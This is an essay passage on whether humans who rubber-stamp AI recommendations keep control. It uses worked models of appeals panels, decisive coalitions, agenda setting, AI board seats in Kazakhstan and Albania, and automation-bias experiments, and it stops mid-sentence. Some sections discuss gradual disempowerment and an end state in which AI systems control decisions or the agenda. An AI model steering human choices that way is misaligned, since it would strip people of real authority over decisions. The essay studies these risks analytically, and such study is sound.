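# Rubber-stamping AI recommendations in collective decisions, and whether it amounts to a loss of human control

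## What rubber-stamping a machine's recommendation means

Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without a review that could have led to a different decision. Critics have long accused boards and parliaments of it, and the charge now extends to people who approve recommendations made by software. Benefit offices, courts, hospitals and armed forces use software that proposes what to do in a case, and many of them require an official or a committee to approve the proposal. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes this human check as one of the most popular answers that AI developers give to worries about their systems. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight for some systems, including the ability to override or disregard their output. How much protection these checks give depends on what the reviewer does before approving a proposal, which is hard for outsiders to see.

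### Three panels with the same record

In an invented example, five-member panels in three towns decide, by majority vote, appeals from people whom the welfare office has refused a benefit. Each file holds the claimant's forms, some medical letters and the office's reasons for refusing, and comes with a machine's recommendation to allow or dismiss the appeal. A recommendation here is a proposed decision in a particular case, which has no effect until someone with the right to decide adopts it. Each panel hears 1,000 appeals a year and decides 980 of them as the machine recommended.

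Members of the *reviewing panel* spend about forty minutes reading each file and argue about it before they vote. They accept the machine's recommendation in 980 cases because they think it is right, and override it in the other 20.

The *trusting panel* reads few files. Before adopting the machine, its members decided 300 old appeals unaided, then compared their answers and the machine's with a higher court's later rulings. The machine had made fewer mistakes than they had, so they agreed to follow it in most cases. They still read every file with late medical evidence and a random one in twenty of the rest. All 20 of their overrides come from those files.

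The *signing panel* gets sixty files in a three-hour sitting, or three minutes a file. The chair reads out the recommendation, nobody objects, and the members sign. The panel departs from the machine's recommendation in 20 cases. In each, the machine proposed allowing the appeal but a clerk had found a page missing, and the panel routinely dismisses appeals with missing pages.

The signing panel is clearly rubber-stamping. The trusting panel is harder to classify. Its members defer to an adviser, which means they adopt the adviser's judgement in place of their own because it is the adviser's. They have also delegated, because they handed over a class of decisions on purpose, for reasons they could state, and kept the means to check the work and take the decisions back. People routinely do this with accountants and doctors.

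If we consider each file separately, though, the trusting panel rubber-stamps too. Nobody read most of those 980 files, so no review could have changed their outcomes. The members reviewed the machine instead, by reading a random sample of files. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would call this an asynchronous check. A person periodically looks at past operations, and any correction changes the system's future behaviour but not the decisions already in force. (If the panel reads a sampled file before voting on it, it can still save that appeal.) Such a check can be quite effective at detecting a rise in errors. If the machine's error rate rose to 10%, a random sample of 50 files would contain about five errors, and the chance of its containing none would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. The panel would very probably see signs of the problem within the year, provided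 its members recognise an error when they read one. But that is little comfort to a claimant who lost in the meantime, because she asked for five people to look at her case and nobody did.

### Why the approval rate settles so little

An auditor who has only the figure of 98% cannot tell the panels apart, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong ones that the panel catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that it overturns by mistake. Then

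approval rate = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

One equation with three unknowns has many solutions. Here are a few that all give 98%, for 1,000 appeals with only two possible outcomes:

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones the panel catches | Correct ones it overturns | Approvals | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 80 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 980 | 116 |

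The top row shows a good machine with a flawless reviewing panel. In the middle row, the machine makes five times as many errors and the panel catches one in five of them. The bottom row fits the signing panel, whose departures are unrelated to the merits and so overturn correct recommendations about as often as random choice would. That panel leaves claimants slightly worse off than if it had signed everything.

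A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and a few overrides are weak evidence against it. The panels differ in how they would have voted had the recommendation been different. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches a running system and chooses not to step in. The supervisor doesn't change that output but would have stopped a defective one. An auditor could test for this difference by planting wrong recommendations among the files, or by giving a second panel the same file with the recommendation reversed. Most of the reviewing panel's votes should stay the same, while the signing panel's would flip. The trusting panel would also follow a planted error in most files, so besides testing single files, the auditor has to check how the panel chose its machine and what it does with its sample.

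*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers write down a reason when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they disagree, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. Evidence of rubber-stamping is found among the agreements, although most offices would think first of auditing the overrides because those look like the anomalies.

All three panels have the same formal design, with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what a machine proposes. Baum and Laux split this ordinary sense in two. They keep "in the loop" for processes that cannot finish without the person's contribution, and compare that person to a gate. When the machine's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, the person is "on the loop" and more like a switch. The five panel members are in the loop, because there is no decision without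 their vote. But someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so out of habit without judging, is also in the loop by this definition, and Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is not an overseer.

This is why the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people more than it should. *Humanwashing* points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, it creates an incentive to say that a system has a human in the loop and give no further detail. Human approval of machine recommendations is also spreading well beyond public offices. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, ask their users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. A person who uses an agent to book travel or edit files does a small version of the panel's job.

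The signing panel has three minutes for a file that takes forty to review, so its members couldn't review it properly even if they tried. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats in-the-loop control as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. The reviewing panel reads its files, but its members also see the recommendation and can be influenced by automation bias, even when they are trying hard. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it.

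### A score and a page of advice

The kind of recommendation matters. Many older decision aids produce a risk score, which is a number or a band such as "high" that estimates how likely an outcome is. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a score for the chance that an offender will commit another crime. The judge still has to decide on parole or sentence, and weighs the score alongside legal reasoning, knowledge of the case and a sense of what is right. Baum and Laux describe the score and the judge's own reasoning as separate until the judge decides. The judge could have reached the same view by other means.

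The appeals panel might receive a score of 0.81, meaning an estimated 81% probability that the office was wrong to refuse the benefit. The members would still have to work out what the dispute is about and which letter in the file is relevant, and write the reasons that the claimant receives.

A language model can do all of that for them. Its recommendation may be two pages containing a summary of the file, a statement of the issue, a proposed outcome and draft reasons. The statement of the issue matters because, as the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." Suppose the claimant missed a deadline. The draft might state the issue as whether she had a good excuse, when a member who read the file without the draft would have asked whether the office had sent its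 letter to the right address. A panel that rejects the model's answer about the excuse has exercised some judgement, but it may never consider the address.

The wording of a model's input can also change its advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave language models the same probabilities, described as either gains or losses. The description mostly affected whether the model made a recommendation at all, and seldom changed a yes to a no. People rated the advice given after loss wording as presenting more risk and as more directive. A panel sees only one version and cannot know what advice the other would have produced.

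Giving reviewers an explanation with a recommendation may not help them spot a bad one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks. It compared a bare AI prediction with the same prediction plus a written explanation, which was made more persuasive for some participants than for others. The explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy, but they did increase people's reliance on the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Following the AI when it is wrong is over-reliance, so the explanations seem to have made people agree more often without helping them judge when they should.

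That result should not be given too much weight on its own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier findings conflict, with some explanations helping people use AI advice more efficiently and others increasing over-reliance. The type of explanation probably matters a good deal. Still, a signing panel that receives only a risk score has to write its own reasons in the letter to the claimant, and may notice while writing them that they do not hold up. If a language model drafts the letter, the panel can skip that step, and the letter will still look as if the panel had read the file.

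### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised this worry before any of these systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene in a machine that learns, though they tend to assume they can with any machine they have built. The draughts-playing programs of his day could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought people might in principle come to understand any machine they made, but perhaps only after it had finished its task, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

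Wiener saw that the power to intervene is worth little without the information to use it. He compared the situation to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but no signals arrive about where the limbs are, so that the patient cannot stand. The signing panel is in much the same state. Its veto works perfectly well, and the members have no idea when to use it. (Wiener had in mind machines too fast for people to follow. The panel's difficulty is sixty files in an afternoon, but the effect is similar.)

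Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was alarmed by how readily its users confided in it. His 1972 article quoted Wiener's passage and declared that the situation it described had arrived. He argued that policy makers who relied on systems such as the Pentagon's war games had stopped making decisions but still believed they were making them. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, centres on the difference between calculating and judging. Its introduction, reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), borrows Hannah Arendt's description of Pentagon officials who calculated and did not judge. Calculation here means reaching an answer by formal steps, while judgement draws on values and on an understanding of human life that comes from having lived one.

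Weizenbaum's conclusion was moral. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Replying to a critical review in *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His objection was instead that a computer comes to know the world differently from a person, so he argued that its intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.

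This objection is most damaging to the trusting panel, whose whole defence is that the machine makes fewer mistakes. On Weizenbaum's view, a low error rate does not answer the objection. But the passage that Berry quotes also contains a weaker claim, tied to its date, that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Someone who thinks that machines have changed enough since 1976 can accept this weaker claim and still side with the trusting panel, but could not do so if they accepted the stronger one.

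### Has the power to decide moved?

Wiener also supposed that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have dominated the actions of a less intelligent master, even though the master kept every legal right over him. In all three towns, the five panel members likewise keep formal authority, the right under the rules to make the decision. It is less clear whether they also keep real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided. The reviewing panel seems to have it. The signing panel seems to have lost it without anyone choosing this, and the trusting panel has given most of it away on terms it wrote itself. So one thing to establish about any actual court or agency is whether the power to decide has moved.

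People disagree about what to call it when an appeals panel rubber-stamps a machine's recommendations. It could be a loss of control, and a grave one if thousands of panels do the same and forget how to decide an appeal without the machine. That is one route to what some writers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society's main systems by small steps. Or it could be sensible delegation, of a kind institutions have always relied on, to an adviser that is better at the job.

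## Who decides when the machine advises and people sign

Power over a decision can pass from one party to another without any change in the rules about who decides. Economists noticed this in firms long before the current worries about AI. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, and top executives often approve plans from divisions that understand the business better than they do. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a small mathematical model of this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

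### When it makes sense to approve without knowing

In the model, a principal has the right to choose among several options, and an adviser (the "agent" in the paper) makes proposals. At first neither knows how good the options are. The principal investigates and finds out with probability *E*, and the adviser finds out with probability *e*. If the principal finds out, she picks the option that is best for her. If she learns nothing, she approves the adviser's proposal, because some of the options are so bad that guessing would be worse. In those cases the adviser has real authority, although the principal could have said no.

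The model also needs α, the degree to which the adviser's and the principal's interests agree. The simplest reading of α is the chance that both have the same favourite option. When a machine advises an appeals panel, α is the chance that a machine with the relevant facts recommends the outcome the panel would choose if it had the same facts. This definition doesn't require the machine to have preferences.

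Checking takes effort, and each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. Let the cost be ½*E*², in units of what the best option is worth. The panel's expected gain is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)α*e* − ½*E*²

The first term covers the cases in which the panel finds out the answer, and the second covers those in which it relies on the machine. A small increase in *E* adds 1 − α*e* to the first two terms for each unit of *E*, and costs *E*. The panel does best where these are equal:

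*E* = 1 − α*e*

So the better informed the adviser is, the less the panel checks. If α is 0.9 and a new machine raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.95, the panel's own chance of finding out falls from 0.55 to about 0.15. The other figures below follow from the same assumptions.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel finds out for itself | 55% | 14.5% |
| Machine's proposal goes through because the panel knows no better | 22.5% | 81.2% |
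| Panel ends up with the outcome it would want | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| Machine's proposal goes through and is not what the panel would want | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Neither finds out, and nothing happens | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Share of the machine's proposals that the panel overrides | 5.5% | 1.5% |

(For an appeals panel, "nothing happens" would mean that the office's refusal stands.)

The panel in this example is neither lazy nor subject to automation bias. It checks exactly as much as is worth the effort, and with a better machine it comes close to rubber-stamping. Its expected gain, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises from 0.60 to 0.87, which is strong support for treating deference as ordinary delegation. But the fourth row is evidence against that view, since it shows more than three times as many cases in which the panel approves something it wouldn't have wanted. This happens because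 the new machine has a proposal far more often than the old one, its proposals suit the panel no better, and the panel catches fewer of the bad ones.

The calculation also assumes that the panel is right about α. If it believes that α is 0.9 and the true figure is 0.6, it will still find out for itself in only 14.5% of cases, but will now approve an outcome it wouldn't have wanted in about 32% of cases. Overrides would rise from 1.5% to 5.8% of proposals, which would be a clue only to someone who knew what rate to expect, since an override rate of 6% does not look alarming by itself.

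I have held *e* fixed here, but Aghion and Tirole let the adviser choose how hard to work.

An adviser who expects the principal to overrule him puts in less effort, so a principal who wants good proposals may do well to check less, or even to hand over the formal right to decide. Another reason to delegate is that people are more willing to take a job that lets them decide things they care about. Neither reason carries over easily to software, whose effort does not drop when a panel overrules it. A panel that gives up control to a machine still saves itself work, but it gets no extra effort from the machine in return.

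The model also bears on public offices that are overloaded or pressed for time. If the panel supervises ten such machines and the burden depends on its total checking, the formula becomes *E* = (1 − α*e*)/10, and the panel finds out for itself in about 1.5% of cases. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with little time makes only a cursory investigation, and that one who trusts the adviser enough makes none.

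Sharing the responsibility can also weaken the check. Suppose each of five members carries the full burden of their own checking but gets only a fifth of the benefit. With *e* at 0.95, each member has about a 2.6% chance of finding out, and the chance that at least one does is about 12.4%, compared with 14.5% for one person who gets the whole benefit. If the burden rises steeply enough with each person's effort, adding people improves the check instead.

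In this model, better advice always helps a single panel with a fixed adviser, but it may not help a whole society. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they learn for themselves, and AI gives them less reason to do so. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit in the paper's model, but when AI agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. An appeals panel that stops working through files might contribute to such a loss, because it also stops producing the reasoned decisions that new members learn from.

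### Counting the coalitions that can decide

A second model is useful because a panel also has to vote. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. On a five-member panel that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

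Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. They describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people have a role in the decision.
- *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power and so enter the decisive coalitions.
- *AI agenda control* means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

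The model's formal end state is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices", which the paper treats as the point of irreversibility.

Suppose some members of the appeals panel always vote as the machine advises. In effect the machine casts their votes, so we can count it as a participant with one vote for each of those members.

| Members who always follow the machine | Minimal coalitions | Those that include the machine | Those made up only of people |
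|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first member to defer changes the composition of the minimal coalitions but not their number or their size, which is still three. An auditor who tracked only number and size would therefore miss the change. Once a second member defers, the machine's recommendation needs one more vote to pass, and the other three members must all oppose it to defeat it. Once a third defers, the recommendation decides every case, even though the machine has no vote. However carefully the other two members read each file, they can't change the outcome unless they persuade one of the three.

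Few people follow a machine every time, and this way of counting is misleading when members defer only in some cases. Suppose each of the five members reads one file in ten, picked at random, and follows the machine in the rest. The count is still ten human coalitions, because no member always defers. Yet in 99.1% of cases at least three members follow the machine, which is enough for its recommendation to win. If the five agreed to read the same tenth of the files, the panel would keep control of 10% of its cases instead of less than 1%, for the same amount of reading.

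### A member who always agrees, and a human dictator

Whether someone who always defers to the AI counts as a human decision-maker depends on whether we count by the rules or by behaviour. Under the rules, any three members can outvote the other two however they came to their views, so the signing panel has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The table above is based on behaviour and gives a different answer. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. They also want evaluations to measure when AI systems influence outcomes, which suggests that they mean to catch such cases. An agency that relied on its list of members would miss them, because the signing panel would look entirely human.

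In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux names some signs that do concern behaviour, including how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. An observer could tell immediately from the time limit that the signing panel was rubber-stamping recommendations.

The override rate is less reliable. Aghion and Tirole had already suggested measuring real authority by how often principals overrule their advisers, but they noted that advisers don't make proposals they know will be overruled. Software trained on the panel's past decisions can do much the same, because it will tend to propose what the panel would have decided anyway. Overrides would then become rare because the machine follows the panel, so we can't tell from a falling override rate which of them is in control. We could tell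 by reversing some of the recommendations, as in the test for rubber-stamping.

Another problem with the end state is that a human dictator satisfies it too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) gives the standard definition of a dictatorial rule in social choice theory, which is a rule that always returns a particular voter's favorite option. That voter alone is the only minimal coalition and is decisive for all choices. A jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit also fits the description, because its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors, yet most people would see that as a protection against the concentration of power.

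So the formal end state does not by itself describe a loss of control to AI. The size of the minimal coalition distinguishes the jury from the dictator, but telling a human dictator from a machine also requires knowing who or what is in that coalition. In the interview, Boudreaux describes the end state as one where the AIs are in control, which is a narrower condition than having a single decisive coalition.

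Even the composition can mislead about who is in control. Suppose an official chooses the machine that three panel members always follow, and can adjust it at will. The count would show the machine controlling the panel, when the official actually does. The claimants would have good reason to object to this hidden human ruler. But if nobody steers the machine, the problem is different. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that many AI systems take no account of the preferences of the people they affect. It suggests that this may be an even more extreme form of dictatorship than rule by a human dictator, under whom at least one person's wishes count.

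### Choosing what others may choose from

A machine can also have power over a panel that never defers to it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the general point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), an article directed at colleagues who measured power by who won public disputes. They argued that people also have power when they keep an issue from becoming a dispute, whether or not they do so on purpose. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes would show no conflict or winner.

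Agenda control is power over which options reach the people who choose. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three pathways, because people don't know about the options that an AI system has left out. Suppose forty firms bid for a contract and a machine draws up a shortlist of three. A committee of five then reads all three bids closely and votes. The committee has ten minimal coalitions, all human by any method of counting, but none can award the contract to any of the other thirty-seven firms.

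Agenda control can also work on people who know every option. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a group that votes in several rounds. In each round a single agenda setter proposes a change to the current policy, and the group accepts or rejects it by majority. One of their examples has four policies, which I will call A to D.

 The agenda setter likes A best, then B, C and D. The group starts with D, and its three voters rank the policies like this:

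| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

Three voters currently have policy D. One majority of them prefers C to D, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers A to B. The agenda setter proposes C, then B, then A, and wins each vote. The group ends up with A, although all three voters prefer D to A.

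Even if voters foresee this, C still passes in the first round. If they rejected it, the agenda setter would have two rounds left and would use them to get from D to C and from C to B. So the first vote is a choice between ending at A and ending at B, and voters 1 and 3 prefer A. Earlier work had concluded that foresight would protect voters, but it mostly assumed that the agenda setter had to fix the order of proposals in advance. Here she can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote.

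Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy other than her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Problems with three or more independent dimensions almost always meet this condition, and so does any problem to which she can attach payments or local favours, provided that no voter has a veto. Problems with one or two dimensions typically don't. There must also be a deadline, because other researchers have found that an agenda setter has far less power when the group can keep reopening the question for ever.

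The appeals panel has only two possible outcomes, so if a majority prefers one of them, no order of proposals will lead the panel to the other. Its risk is a misleading statement of the issue. A council that has to settle next year's budget by December is much more exposed to manipulation through the order of proposals, because a budget has many dimensions and the council can't postpone the decision. If one AI system writes all the drafts, it is in the position of agenda setter.

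The agenda setter in the theorem has a fixed ranking of the policies and plans several votes ahead. A language model that drafts options on request may not use its position this way, because it may have no consistent favourite. Its influence on the budget would then be more haphazard. The theorem applies more directly to a finance director who has a favourite and writes the model's instructions.

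### AI systems with a formal seat

In the cases discussed so far, the machine had no official standing. Two governments have gone further and announced that an AI system would hold an office, the most literal form of AI enfranchisement.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a member of its board (Khodjayev, 2025, *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*). *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), the fund's announcement, described SKAI as a "digital independent member" that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October, with the Prime Minister in the chair, according to *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). The *Board of Directors* section of the fund's report for the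 year lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent directors.

SKAI's board seat may not be lawful. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* quotes Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, which allows only natural persons to sit on a board, and finds nothing in the special law on the fund that overrides this rule. Someone might therefore challenge decisions in which SKAI took part.

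Even if the seat is lawful, the vote gives SKAI little power. If the board decides by a majority of its eight members, a proposal needs five votes, so SKAI can change the result only when exactly four of the seven people are in favour (leaving aside any casting vote for the chair). The government, as the fund's sole shareholder, chooses the board and can also take the seat away. By contrast, the machine that advises the signing panel has no vote but decides nearly everything. If SKAI gains real authority, it will more likely be because it has absorbed seventeen years of board decisions and the other directors find it easier to ask SKAI than to look things up. In the earlier model, SKAI's *e* would be high and the other directors' *E* would fall.

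A visible seat might even make people more cautious. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants judged whether each partner was a person or an AI, and said they were less willing to adopt what a partner had expressed when they believed it was an AI. Pressure to conform worked in the other direction, favouring whatever was close to the group's norm. The experiment is only suggestive because it did not involve boards or binding votes, but directors might resist advice from SKAI more than the same advice from a colleague who had got it from a machine.

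Albania first promised that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). A week later, Diella addressed parliament from two large screens. It said it was there to help people, not replace them, and opposition members banged on their tables (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

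Diella had no formal authority. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW also found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot". At that stage, the arrangement looked more like an extension of the Prime Minister's power than a transfer of power to AI.

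Who builds such a system matters too. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). If such an agency also controlled the software that evaluates bids, α could be very low for the public but quite high for people the agency favours.

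The government's later plans are less theatrical and probably more important. In 2026 Rama presented a new public procurement system, which the state had yet to build. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he gave an assurance that humans would still make the decisions. In the same speech he said that Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Diella would therefore have considerable control over the agenda, though no vote. Technical specifications determine which firms can bid, so the official who signs the award may be choosing from a field that Diella has already narrowed.

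## Automation bias: how often individuals follow wrong advice

Requiring an official to approve a machine's recommendations protects people only if the official rejects the wrong ones. Psychologists began to study whether people do this in the 1990s, when pilots were getting used to computerised cockpits, and found that people often rely too much on automation. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a member of an appeals panel dismisses a good appeal because the machine recommended dismissal. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the machine lists the files that contain late medical evidence but leaves one out, and the panel member never opens that file.

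*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students had gauges that were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event far more often than students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many students followed it even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

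### Measuring over-reliance

The three appeals panels had the same approval rate, so a useful measure has to be based on the cases in which the machine was wrong. If the machine gets 50 out of 1,000 cases wrong, a careful reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 and a reviewer who overrides 50 at random both agree with it 95% of the time. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer follows. It is zero for the careful reviewer and about 95% for the random one.

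Over-reliance has to be measured alongside how often the reviewer overrides correct advice, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero. A reviewer who overrides 5% of recommendations at random would be expected to override 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, so her overrides carry no information about the cases. A reviewer adds something only if she overrides a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones.

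Someone who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can account for this by comparing people who receive the machine's advice with people who don't, or by asking each person for an answer before showing the advice. Medical researchers who ask for an answer first often count "negative consultations", in which a person abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

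When the answer is a number, a person can also go part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is the share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice that they close. If a doctor first estimates 40%, an AI estimates 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In a study of family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help, the figure was about 54%. A weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so a doctor who moves that far isn't necessarily biased.

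### From 7% to 80%

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But wrong AI advice also led them to abandon correct first estimates, at a rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

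Soldiers may have only seconds to decide. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

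In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

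Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, though they say their data cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between people had heard a great deal about AI's mistakes.

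Shaw and Nave (2026) found much higher rates in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale either way.

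In the first study, of 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, by about 12 points out of 100, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had seen more wrong answers.

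The 80% figure is easy to misread because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm. On the same figures, an assistant that was right on only 37% of puzzles would leave people slightly better off than having none, if they treated it as they did in the experiment. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so participants most likely gained on average by surrendering to it. People who see deference as ordinary delegation could cite this experiment as readily as those who worry about it.

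The experiments also differ in what they count.

| Experiment | When people saw the AI's answer | What counts as following | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | Two weeks after giving their own | Wrong advice overturns a correct estimate | about 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Right after giving their own | Switching to the wrong answer when the advice is wrong | 8.3% |
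| Kahn and colleagues, public | Right after giving their own | Switching to the wrong answer when the advice is wrong | 18.2% |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | When they chose to ask | Adopting a wrong answer after asking for it | 79.8% |
| Shaw and Nave, third study, with a bonus and feedback | When they chose to ask | Adopting a wrong answer after asking for it | 57.7% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the tenfold gap between puzzle solvers and cadets to gullibility alone. The cadets had already given an answer, which they might defend, and those who had chosen the wrong answer themselves could not be counted as switching to it. The puzzle solvers who opened the chatbot probably did so because they were stuck. The tasks differed too, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap comes from whether people answered before seeing the advice. But offices are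 closer to the puzzle experiment in this respect, because most machine recommendations arrive with the file, before the reviewer has formed a view.

### When the machine gives reasons

Much of the worry about language models concerns the prose that comes with their recommendations. Marusich and Dhooghe found that written explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions in a classification task. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment at Harvard Business School, tested the same effect in a real selection process with MIT Solve, which awards funding to social ventures. The researchers recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go forward. Some screeners worked alone, some saw only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a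 written rationale.

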